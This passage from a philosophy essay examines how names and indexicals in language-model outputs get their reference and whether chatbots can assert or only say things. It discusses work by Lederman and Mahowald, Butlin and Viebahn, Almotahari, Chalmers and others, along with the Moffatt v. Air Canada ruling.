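A common objection to the view that a language model's words refer to things is that the model learns only from the forms of words, and forms do not determine what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training data have histories of meaningful use, which do determine what they refer to. In the case of A, people named Mont Blanc, others adopted the name, and some of them wrote texts from which version 1 learned, so "Mont Blanc" in A refers to the mountain. If version 1 had output that Mont Blanc is in Norway, the output would have been false about that mountain.

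The argument depends on whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen think it probably does, since it uses words and responds to them in mostly normal ways. They admit that membership may require an implicit intention to use words as others do, and they leave open whether models can have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that Kripke required such an intention. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, she is no longer referring to the emperor. Stone and Stojnić reply that the aardvark has a new name with the same spelling. Either way, the case shows how a new naming can break a chain, but not that everyone along a chain must have an intention for it to continue. Nothing in A looks like a new naming.

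It is also hard to say what a name refers to when several people or things share it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a chatbot telling a man called Muhammad his credit score. If the reference of "Muhammad" depends on the main source of the name in the training data, the output might refer to the boxer Muhammad Ali instead. "Mont Blanc" is also the name of a chestnut dessert, but a question about high mountains affects how the model processes the name, so there is reason to connect the output with texts about the mountain. It is less clear what a name refers to when the conversation fits two bearers equally well.

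In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler agrees that outputs can be true or false but denies that Kripke's chains explain this. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design keeps names tied to their earlier referents, much as an intention does in people. Wheeler objects that training treats texts only as data about which words follow which, just as a person could count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say.

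Wheeler thinks instead that reference comes from the designers' purposes. He shares an e-mail account with his son, who is also called Samuel, and their bank's computer sends messages addressed to "Samuel". Each message refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either man when it went out. Similarly, a thermostat displays a true temperature when it works as its makers intended. Wheeler holds that the makers of ChatGPT designed it to produce true and relevant sentences, and that this gives its sentences meaning.

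Wheeler's comparison with counting understates what models learn. He himself writes that a trained model has implicitly acquired a semantics and a conception of the world, which counting "and" could never produce. Relying on designers also leads to an odd result. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, imagine that one team builds a model to measure the probabilities of sentences and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second model's outputs meant anything. An account based on the words' histories avoids this result, because those histories are the same in both cases. The choice of account makes no difference for A, since "Mont Blanc" refers to Mont Blanc on both.

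### Names that no source contained

A history of use seems less helpful when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald begin with the idea that language models are like libraries or photocopiers, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions of their own. They first defend this idea against the objection that models produce new sentences. A program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replace the name with another at random. It might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the name "Plato" has a history of use and the program preserves the structure that makes the original sentence intelligible.

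A program that picked every word at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by luck. Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence would then have no meaning, even though each of its words would. Current language models, by contrast, mostly output intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text. If they had learned from gibberish, they would output gibberish. Their new sentences can therefore get their meaning from the text the models learned from.

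Newly coined names cannot inherit their reference in this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give some facts. Its output described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if the task succeeded, no text in the training data used that name for him.

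In their harder example, a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have named the parts earlier, because the picture did not exist. Suppose version 1 draws a row of mountains, labels the tallest "Mount Orla", and outputs "Mount Orla is higher than the others." This looks like a true sentence about part of the drawing.

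Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways in which human intentions might supply the reference:

- **Human feedback in training.** Models without this stage also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably do the same tasks.
- **The model's creators.** The case of the two teams counts against this.
- **The user.** A random process might happen to produce the same prompt. The answer would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no user intended anything.
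- **The reader.** Imagine that a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain. A listener could learn about the weather from the frog, but its croak would not be a word.

Lederman and Mahowald find the appeal to readers the most promising of the four, but they think it needs more work to exclude the frog. Coined names would be easy to explain if models had intentions, because a model could then introduce a name much as a person does. Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a system has intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that coined names are some evidence that models have intentions in this undemanding sense, which does not require consciousness.

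Stone and Stojnić think a new name doesn't need a matching intention, even when a person coins it. Suppose a friend plays the Marion Starlight game with another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind, but misremembers the facts and describes Robespierre. They think the friend's text is about Robespierre. This is doubtful, because one could equally say that the friend named Barras and then got him wrong, much as Lucy gets Peano wrong.

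Their other example is better. A friend draws a rooster and a frog and says, "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", although she meant to name them the other way round. Her words assign the names, and her private intention seems not to matter. The same goes for Mount Orla, since anyone can see the label beside the tallest peak. If an output can introduce a name at all, this explains what the name refers to. But the friend was trying to name something, so her case doesn't show that a system with no intentions could do so. Lederman and Mahowald note that one could accept inherited meaning and deny that coined names refer, but would then have to treat text that seems meaningful as meaningless.

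A reporter can often avoid the problem by replacing a coined name with a description. "Version 1 said that the tallest mountain in its drawing is higher than the others" is clearer than a report that uses the name "Mount Orla", which would puzzle anyone who had not seen the label.

### Character and content

Names usually keep the same reference from one conversation to the next, but words such as "now" and "this" do not. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguishes two kinds of meaning in such words. The character of a word is the constant rule that speakers learn, and its content is what it contributes to a proposition on a particular occasion. The character of "now" is roughly the rule that it refers to the time of the utterance, so when someone says "now" at noon on Monday, its content is noon on Monday.

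A character can be treated mathematically as a function from contexts to contents. If c is the context, then

content = character(c).

"This one is higher" therefore has the same character but different contents when it appears beside different pictures. "Today" said on Monday and "yesterday" said on Tuesday have different characters but the same content. An indirect report often has to change the words in this way to preserve the content.

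What "now" refers to depends only on the time of the utterance, and what "I" refers to depends only on the speaker, although who or what the speaker of an output is remains disputed. The rule for "this" is less definite, because a speaker could usually be indicating any of many things. According to Stone and Stojnić, Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines what "this" refers to, and that pointing only makes that intention visible. If he was right and version 1 has no intentions, "this one" in D refers to nothing.

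Stone and Stojnić think that the rules of language determine more of what words refer to. In their model, a conversation has a running list of things a speaker could refer to, ordered by prominence. Each new sentence or gesture can change the order, and "she" refers to the most prominent female on the list. Their evidence includes an odd sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The sensible interpretation is that Bush worships Thatcher. But people hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, because he is in the same position in the first half of the sentence. They do so even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher.

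This is good evidence that intentions do not always override grammar, but weaker evidence that they never matter, because the sentence was chosen for the conflict between its grammatical pattern and good sense. Stone and Stojnić defend the broader claim at length elsewhere. For D, the question is whether the conversation alone is enough to single out one mountain.

### Which mountain is "this one"?

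In D, the user's photograph of Elbrus is the most recent item in the conversation, and it shows a single mountain. "One" stands for "mountain" because mountains are the topic, and the comparison is with Mont Blanc, which the user has been discussing. The content of D is therefore that the mountain in the photograph is higher than Mont Blanc, which is true.

The user's upload works rather like pointing. If he also types "What about this?", version 1's "this one" can refer to whatever his "this" refers to. His intention might then help to fix the reference, even if version 1 has no intentions. But his intention can conflict with the picture, as when he uploads the picture of Elbrus thinking it shows Ben Nevis. D is then true if "this one" refers to the mountain in the picture, and false if it refers to the mountain he has in mind. The mountain in the picture seems the better choice, since the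 picture is what he put into the conversation, and a careful reporter can mention his mistake separately.

If the photograph doesn't reach the model, the rest of the conversation matters. Guinzburg sent ChatGPT a link to her essay, and it replied, "it's a stunning piece", without having retrieved the text. Stone and Stojnić still take "it" to refer to the essay. By the same reasoning, if the user selects a photograph of Elbrus and the upload fails, "this one" may still refer to the mountain in that photograph. D would then be true by luck. A text message that names Elbrus would make the reference clearer.

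But suppose the user forgets to attach anything and types only "And this?" The only mountain in the conversation is Mont Blanc, and version 1 can hardly have said that Mont Blanc is higher than itself. A person who answered "This one is higher" might be looking at another picture. There may be no such picture for version 1, in which case D has no complete content.

A different problem arises if the user uploads photographs of Elbrus and Ben Nevis together, because D is then true of one mountain and false of the other. His question may show which one D is about, for example by asking about the picture on the left. If it doesn't, we could ask version 1 which one it meant. A person who answers that question normally reports what she already had in mind, but version 1's answer may settle the matter for the first time. We could check this by restarting the conversation many times from just after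 D and asking the same question. If the answers were divided between the two mountains, they would be poor evidence of what "this one" had referred to. Even consistent answers would not be conclusive, since the model might favour the first picture whenever someone asks.

A reporter who can't tell which mountain D is about can sometimes still make a weaker report. For example, the two photographs might show Elbrus and Kazbek, another mountain in the Caucasus, both of which are higher than Mont Blanc. The reporter can then say that version 1 said that one of the pictured mountains is higher than Mont Blanc, but she should not name either.

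### "Now", "here" and "the latest model"

In a model's output, "now" refers to the time of the conversation, because that is when the output occurs, even though the model's training data are older. Suppose that version 1's training data don't mention version 2. After the company releases version 2, a user asks version 1 which of the company's models is the latest, and it outputs "Version 1 is now the latest model." This statement is false, even if it would be true of the time when the training data end. It would also be false without "now", because "the latest model" normally means the latest at the time of speaking.

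A human example from Stone and Stojnić supports this. A doctor wants a patient to have her medicine at six. His watch shows four o'clock, so he tells the nurse to give it "in two hours". But the watch stopped an hour ago, and it is really five. A nurse who gives the medicine at seven has followed his instructions, because the two hours run from the actual time, whatever time he has in mind. Similarly, old training data explain why version 1 gets the answer wrong, but they don't change what "now" refers to.

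The conversation can explicitly change the relevant time. If the user asks which model was the latest at the end of 2025, the answer is about 2025. If version 1 outputs "As of the end of my training data, version 1 is the latest model", the opening phrase limits the claim to that time. If the Alpine guide in E says that no mountain in Europe is "now" more famous than Mont Blanc, "now" means 1850 within the performance. By contrast, a system prompt that gives today's date may make an answer more accurate without changing what "now" refers to.

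"Here" is less straightforward, because it is unclear where an output occurs. The computers may be in one country and the user in another. If a user in Chamonix asks for the highest mountain "here" and version 1 outputs "Mont Blanc is the highest mountain here", the word refers to the same place as in the question, not to the location of the data centre. But if the user has not used "here" or mentioned a place, we may have no good reason to choose the user's location over any other. "Here is a list of mountains" avoids this problem, since "here" refers to a place in the text.

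### Where does "Europe" end?

"Europe" is a name, and the rule for what it refers to does not mention the speaker or the time. The name is more like "boot", since people who disagree about the border follow different conventions in using it. The history of the name connects it with the continent but may not settle whether Europe includes Elbrus, because people have used the name both ways.

The conversation may determine what "Europe" refers to in A. If the user has been asking about Russian mountains and has called Elbrus European, "Europe" should include Elbrus, and A is false. If he has said that he leaves out the Caucasus, A is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases in which an output takes over the meaning of a word like "tall" from the user's prompt, and "Europe" in A could work the same way. But a user who asks only for the highest mountain in Europe may never have thought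 about the border. Then nothing he said or intended determines which convention applies, and A is true on one and false on the other.

F avoids this difficulty because its if-clause makes it true wherever the border lies. A reporter can therefore repeat F without working out what version 2's "Europe" includes. To report A, she has to decide whether to specify a border, and she should specify one only if something in the conversation supports it.

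### What a reporter should change

A newspaper reader cannot see the user's photograph, so a report of D should not contain "this one". The report could say "Version 1 said that the mountain in the photograph is higher than Mont Blanc", which stays close to the original. "Version 1 said that Elbrus is higher than Mont Blanc" is more informative, but it suggests that version 1 had identified the mountain, which D doesn't show. It would be safer to write that version 1 said of the mountain in the photograph, which was Elbrus, that it is higher than Mont Blanc.

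For words about time and place, the reporter should use the date or place of the conversation. For example, "In October, version 1 said that it was then the latest model" preserves the false answer, whereas "Version 1 said that it was the latest model when its training data ended" makes the claim true by changing it.

When people report what someone else said, they can repeat a word and leave its meaning to the original speaker. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, she can report that someone said so without knowing which kind of bat it was. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the first speaker's intention then determines the content of Sita's report. The reporter of A cannot rely on this for "Europe", since version 1 may have had no border in mind. She can still write that version 1 said that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe, provided she adds that nothing in the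 conversation showed whether Europe included the Caucasus. Otherwise her readers will assume whichever border they normally use.

When nothing determines what "this one" refers to, a reporter cannot give a faithful indirect report of the output, because there is no complete content to preserve. The reporter can still quote the output and describe the conversation. Suppose the user forgot to attach the photograph and never mentioned Elbrus. The reporter can write that version 1 output "This one is higher" when there was no picture, but should not write that version 1 said that Elbrus is higher than Mont Blanc, even though that is true and the user had meant to ask about Elbrus.

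## Can a model assert, or only say?

People say "The sign says that the road is closed" without thinking that the sign has opinions about the road. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a similar example, "The printer says the ink cartridge is low." If we replace "says" with "asserts" or "insists", either sentence sounds like a joke. "Claims" suits some texts better than others. A guidebook can claim that a path is safe, presumably because we hear the claim as its author's. A timetable says that a train leaves at nine, but we wouldn't normally report that it claims so.

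Usage varies somewhat, but it suggests what each verb commits a reporter to. "The sign says that p" requires the words on the sign, in context, to express p. The reporter can still add that the council forgot to take the sign down and that nobody thinks the road is closed. "The guidebook claims that p" also requires someone who put p forward as true and whom a reader could ask to defend it. So "Version 1 said that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe" can be true in the same way as a report about a sign, even if no model can assert anything. But "said" also has the stronger use found in reports about Galileo, and readers are likely to understand it that way when the words come from something that answers questions in the first person.

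Almotahari warns against using how natural a sentence sounds to decide whether a model can assert. People use verbs like "think" and "say" loosely, so a natural-sounding sentence about a printer doesn't show that the printer does what a person does. The oddness of "the printer asserts" also doesn't prove much about chatbots, which differ from printers in many ways.

### Rules for asserting

Many philosophers explain assertion by a rule that governs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such accounts normative. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), list five versions of the rule. One must assert that p only if

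- p is true,
- one has warrant for p,
- one knows that p,
- one believes that one knows that p, or
- one rationally believes that one knows that p.

A speaker who breaks the rule, such as a liar, still asserts something. So A can still be an assertion even if it is false on one view of Europe's border, or if version 1 had poor grounds for it. The dispute is over whether any such rule applies to version 1 at all, as the rules of chess apply to a player who moves a bishop illegally but not to a cat that knocks the bishop over.

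Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots are more like the player. First, people use chatbots as they do only because the outputs are informative often enough, which suggests that informing people is part of what the outputs are for. Second, chatbots seem to use sentences for different purposes. Researchers worry when a chatbot invents a fact in answer to a question, but much less when it does so in a story that a user requested, and this makes sense only if the answer presents something as a fact. Third, chatbots often behave as people do after making an assertion. If the user who received A objects that Elbrus is higher, version 1, unlike a clock, may explain that it was leaving out the Caucasus, or withdraw the answer.

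### Sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can assert only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if part of its job is to represent how things are. Butlin and Viebahn hold that the outputs of a model with only pretraining have no such function. Pretraining rewarded the model for predicting text, so the only job of its outputs is to be probable. Given the question in A, it might continue with "Mont Blanc" or with another quiz question, and if both were equally common in the training text, neither would be better. Posttraining can change this. If developers reward answers for being correct, or for being "grounded" in a source, the model produces its answers partly because similar ones were accurate, so part of their job may be to describe the world.

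The second requirement is harder to meet. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanctions involve three things. Listeners keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users can easily keep track of a chatbot's mistakes, and human ratings during training may provide the sensitivity. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a current chatbot. It would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when the reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but the complaints don't punish it, and its readings still don't look like assertions.

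They may concede too much about sensitivity. The ratings changed version 1's weights before it produced A, but a user's complaint about A doesn't change them afterwards. The user may get an apology, but the next user to ask has the same chance of getting the same answer. By contrast, a person who misleads her neighbour has to deal with that neighbour again.

The third condition fits some human assertions poorly. A dying witness who names her attacker is surely asserting something, although losing credibility can no longer do her much harm. Butlin and Viebahn could fairly reply that their requirement concerns what kind of speaker she is, and that she belongs to a practice in which credibility matters to people. But then an assertion can function fully on a particular occasion without any threat of sanction, which makes it less obvious why a chatbot's outputs could not function the same way.

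### Intentions about other minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, relies on Paul Grice and P. F. Strawson's older view of assertion. To assert that it is raining, a speaker must intend to cause a belief in her listener, and must also intend that the listener's recognition of this intention help cause the belief. Nobody can have such an intention without a concept of belief. Tiehen argues that models lack this concept because they do not understand causes. On his account, our understanding of minds is a theory of causes and effects, for example that fear causes flight and that beliefs and desires together cause actions.

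His claim about causes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Murcia, in Spain, church records from 1600 to 1836 show that the probability of rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. Prayer might cause rain, but the researchers who studied the records think that drought explains both, since droughts make people pray and also tend to end in rain. In Pearl's notation, do(prayer) means that someone intervenes to make the prayer happen. If the drought explanation is right, then

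P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain).

We cannot tell from the records alone which explanation is right. Pearl concludes that a system can learn about causes from statistics only if it starts with some assumptions about causes. Standard language models start with none, so Tiehen infers that they never come to understand causes or minds, and cannot perform speech acts. He takes no stand on whether they have other kinds of intentions.

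The step from Pearl to language models is the weakest in Tiehen's argument. Tiehen admits that it is controversial and mostly takes it for granted. Unlike a table of rainfall, a large collection of text contains people's conclusions about causes, possibly including the explanation of the prayers in Murcia. People also learn much of what they know about causes by being told. Tiehen points out that defining pain as something that bodily damage causes doesn't help a learner with no grasp of "causes", but whether a model lacks that grasp is the point at issue. Models also do fairly well at predicting what a character with a false belief will do in tests. Tiehen replies that they do this by a different mechanism from ours, which may be true, but they could still understand.

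The view that assertion requires a full set of intentions is also demanding. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, mentions a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. We understand her, although she hardly intends us to recognise her intention. Williams and Bayne add that adults often converse using much cruder ways of tracking what others think than the view requires. If every assertion needed the full set of intentions, much ordinary talk might not count as assertion.

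### Respect between speakers

Almotahari argues from what conversation partners owe each other. He starts with Grice's idea that speakers cooperate by fitting what they say to the accepted purpose of a conversation. A speaker has "discursive respect" for her partner if she is disposed to give his conversational goal proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. This need not involve admiration. A boxer respects an opponent's left hook by taking it into account. The argument has six steps:

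1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that people do when an assertion succeeds.
5. Only someone who can be a cooperative speaker can pass on knowledge in that way.
6. So present-day language models cannot assert anything.

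Almotahari defends step 2 indirectly. If I ask a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help, and walk off when he says yes because I was only curious, I have treated him badly. Respect in a joint activity calls for respect in return, because otherwise one partner is exploiting the other's efforts. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same. But a user who closes the browser tab mid-answer doesn't owe the chatbot an explanation or an apology. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to players who feel uncomfortable hurting a virtual dog even though they know it isn't a dog.

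The argument on the other side is that listeners can learn the same things from a machine as from a person. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. Almotahari can agree that passengers learn the same thing from both. We also learn the time from a reliable clock, and a monkey learns of danger from another monkey's call. In his view, assertion passes on knowledge in a different way, because the person asserting gives her word.

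Almotahari defines respect by how one deliberates and acts, but he tests for it by asking whether we could wrong the one who has it. This leaves a gap in the argument, because someone could meet the definition and fail the test. An angel whom nothing can hurt or inconvenience could still take great care over everybody's questions. Walking away from her in mid-sentence might wrong nobody, but her careful answers would still seem to be assertions. Almotahari could reply that we owe even an angel a polite goodbye, but he suggests that the duty depends on a conversation partner's being vulnerable to a certain kind of harm, and the angel is not.

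His conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because he reserves "assertion" for speech that transmits knowledge in this cooperative way. He allows that in everyday English even very young children assert things, so a newspaper that used the word in its everyday sense would not contradict him.

### Full agents, props and beginners

At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then argue, from the connections between mental capacities, that something that can understand and answer questions also has beliefs, desires and intentions. They reject mistakes and odd behaviour as counterevidence, because children also make things up and wander off in the middle of conversations,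 and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

Sceptics will question the first observation. They can agree that ChatGPT "answered" while using the word loosely or as part of a pretence. Cappelen and Dever reject both readings, partly because of how people respond when pressed. Someone who says that it is three o'clock will usually correct this to two minutes to three, but someone who says that ChatGPT answered her question will probably stand by it. This is some evidence that she isn't speaking loosely. But "answer", like "say", may have a literal sense that requires very little of its subject. A search engine answers questions in that sense, and it would be rash to infer from this that it has beliefs.

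Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends the pretence reading. He compares a chatbot to a prop in a game of make-believe. Its outputs mean nothing literally, but they have meaning within the game, and we can learn about the world by playing. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots too much like calculators, differing only in being more convincing props. They think chatbots are more like human speakers than calculators are, and not just in appearance.

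Williams and Bayne themselves propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who, when asked what she did today, may say "zoo!" Whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo is hard to decide, because she has only some of the abilities that assertion involves, and has those only in part. Williams and Bayne think the same is true of chatbots, though they have a different mix of features. A chatbot can defend an answer at length, which a toddler cannot, but a toddler has a body and plainly has interests. They think chatbots partly meet the other requirements too. For instance, researchers have located internal states in models that start or stop tasks such as translating a text, and these may play some of the role of intentions. Williams and Bayne conclude that the thermometer is not even a proto-asserter, because it responds to complaints but has too few of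 the other relevant features. It cannot defend its readings or switch from reporting to joking.

Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, deny that there can be beginners in this sense. They hold that promising, asserting and betting do not come in degrees. This is plausible for betting, since a person has either placed a bet or not, but less plausible for asserting, which children learn to do over several years. A graded account still leaves a reporter with a practical problem. A newspaper cannot print "Version 1 proto-asserted that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe", and the account does not settle whether it would be true to write "asserted" instead.

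Leighton thinks we should stop looking for a single answer. Theories of language agree on much of what models do and disagree about what else real speech requires. He therefore asks in what sense models take part in language, and why we want to know. Models are responsive to norms, because their outputs change under correction and people can use them in further reasoning. But they do not own norms, because they do not treat their claims as commitments for which others may hold them to account. Responsiveness may be enough if we want to know how a conversation reached a conclusion, but ownership matters if we want to know whom to blame for a false statement.

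Leighton's distinction is useful, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. Most of these philosophers understand assertion to include accepting responsibility for what one says. If Leighton is right that models do not own norms, then they do not assert in this sense, and the weaker verb "said" fits what he thinks they do.

### Asserting through a machine

Someone other than the model might accept responsibility for what it says. In proxy assertion, one person asserts something through another, as when a spokeswoman reads out a minister's statement. Philip Nickel, whose work Williams and Bayne discuss, gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The father is responsible for the request, though the girl makes it. Nickel holds that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

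This works well where an organisation has endorsed the outputs in advance. Green and Michel imagine a police department whose computer issues traffic fines. The department endorses every notice, even though no officer has read it. But nobody has endorsed A in this way. The company that makes version 1 probably has no view about Mont Blanc, and the user was asking a question. If he copies A into a letter to a friend, he asserts it himself, but that doesn't turn the original output into his assertion, or the company's.

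Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions but, as Williams and Bayne report, they distinguish two kinds of proxy. A spokeswoman who reads from a script passes on the minister's assertion and makes none of her own. A spokeswoman who answers journalists' questions freely makes her own assertions about what the minister thinks, and others can blame her if she gets it wrong. A chatbot composes its answers, so it seems like the second spokeswoman, but her role requires all the abilities that chatbots are disputed to have. Treating the chatbot like the first spokeswoman avoids that dispute but ignores how much the chatbot contributes.

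Courts can assign responsibility for what a chatbot says without deciding whether it can assert anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot's answer indicated that he could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the date the airline issued his ticket. Another page of the website ruled this out, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650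 Canadian dollars in damages.

The airline did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but the tribunal didn't need to know. It had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make its information accurate and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. A misprinted timetable could raise the same questions. The ruling therefore establishes who is liable for a false statement on a company's website, but not whether the chatbot asserted the false rule or whether the airline asserted it through the chatbot. A careful reporter can write that the airline's chatbot said Moffatt could apply later, and that the tribunal held the airline responsible.

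### What the Alpine guide said

E would raise a problem even if everyone agreed that models can assert. Version 1's speech in praise of Mont Blanc resembles an actor's lines, because the user asked for a performance. If the user objected that Elbrus is higher, he would be missing the point, though the same objection to A would be reasonable.

This difference is a problem for Mallory's view. If all conversation with chatbots is make-believe, then A and E are both part of a game, and E is also part of a second game inside it. Mallory could say that in the outer game the chatbot asserts A but only acts out E. That seems right, but then even a fictionalist needs to distinguish asserting from acting a part.

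An instruction to play a role doesn't always produce a pretence. Many users who tell a chatbot to answer as an experienced doctor want accurate medical information. Similarly, a museum guide in costume may speak as a miner of 1850 and still be telling visitors how deep the mine was, and they can complain if her figure is wrong. A role prevents assertion only when speaker and listener treat the words as something other than information about the world. In E, a flourish about a mountain without equal is probably part of the act. But if the user then asks the guide how long the climb takes because he plans to make it next week, the answer has a different purpose, even if the guide keeps the accent. The role then gives no reason to deny that the answer is an assertion, though all the general reasons remain.

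The best report of E mentions the role, as in "Speaking as an Alpine guide of 1850, version 1 said that Mont Blanc has no equal in Europe." Without the opening phrase, the sentence may still be true in the weak sense of "said", but readers will think version 1 was answering a question about mountains. "Version 1 claimed that Mont Blanc has no equal in Europe" is false if the speech was only a performance.

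### What Robin's worksheet tests

Zheng and colleagues group acting a part with reading aloud because neither presents the words as the speaker's own claim. Their worksheet experiment used 200 statements about everyday objects, and several checks suggest that the models weren't just reacting to familiar wording. Rewording the second half of "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", or putting other material between the halves, generally did not make the sentence more acceptable. The worksheet also had much less effect when the first half of the sentence did not come from it. When Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", acceptance fell by 4 percentage points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it, both far below the gains for the sentence she read out.

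The researchers then looked at how the models reach such judgments. In the theory they used, a listener works out a speaker's situation by asking in which situations the speaker would have chosen those words. If u is an utterance and s a situation, then

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

Here P(s) is how likely the situation was beforehand, S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to produce the utterance, and L(s | u) is how likely the listener should think the situation is after hearing it. If S(u | s) is zero, L(s | u) must be zero, however common the situation is. The researchers described twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence and beliefs, and what she was doing. They asked each model what Robin would say in each one. Separately, they gave the model her words and asked which situation she was likely to be in.

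The models' answers as speakers and as listeners often didn't match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. Seven of the twelve models predicted that she would call it unsafe, and ruled out "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." This fits a rule that people should assert only what they believe. But when the same models were given that sentence, they accepted the skywalk case as a possible explanation. With reasoning switched on, the models as listeners accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the model family, compared with 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning.

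The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation for the mismatch. When they judged the sentence without any context, in 70 per cent of the reasoning texts they rejected it by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. They never argued, in any context, from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, such texts do not always reflect the process that produced an answer.

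This gives Tiehen some support, since he would expect this result if models judge speakers without reasoning about their minds. The support is weak because the experiment did not compare the models with people on the same task, and people may use rules of thumb too. It is also little evidence about whether models themselves assert, because even as "speakers" the models were only predicting what Robin would say. A child can assert that the gate is closed before she can explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence, and a program with one rule about the phrase "but I don't believe that" could reject the sentence without asserting anything. A more direct test would examine a model's own answers, for example whether version 1 ever outputs "Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe, but I don't believe that" when someone asks for the highest mountain. Even if it never did, Butlin and Viebahn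 would still ask what version 1 stands to lose by being wrong.

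## Who is the subject of the report?

A user who has seen both A and C might complain, "It said that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe, and then denied it." A and C come from separate conversations, so the complaint is true only if "it" refers to one thing that produced both answers and "Europe" covers the same territory in both.

Philosophers who discuss this problem usually want to know which thing, if any, has a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, starts from the more modest question in his title. He credits chatbots only with quasi-beliefs, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as belief, whether or not it really believes anything. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list five requirements that he sets for an interlocutor, the thing a user is talking to:

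- **Interactivity:** it really processes the inputs and produces the outputs that it seems to.
- **Persistence:** it lasts through a conversation.
- **Coherence:** its apparent beliefs and desires fit together.
- **Faithfulness:** the beliefs and desires (or quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires) that a theory attributes to it are the ones it appears to have.
- **Unity:** it is a single system.

### Models, machines and conversations

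The obvious candidate is the model, meaning the fixed architecture and weights of version 1. On this reading, A, C and E have the same subject, and the complaint is fair except for the word "then", which wrongly suggests a change of mind. Chalmers rejects the model for three reasons. It is an abstract function that might never run on any computer. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas running copies of it do. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. The lack of coherence is a serious problem for reports of belief, but none of the three objections is a strong one against reports of speech, since people report what a novel says even though it is also abstract and unchanging and may contradict itself.

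Another candidate is the physical instance, a particular piece of hardware running the model. Companies spread one conversation over many machines, so a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next. A single processor also handles many conversations at once. If the physical instance were the subject, whether A, C and E had one subject or several would depend on which machines were free. An engineer looking for a faulty processor might want to know which machine produced a reply, but hardly anyone else who reports what a chatbot said would.

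A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of the hardware. If the subject is a virtual instance, A, C and E each have a different subject. One instance said that Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in Europe and another denied it, so no instance contradicted itself.

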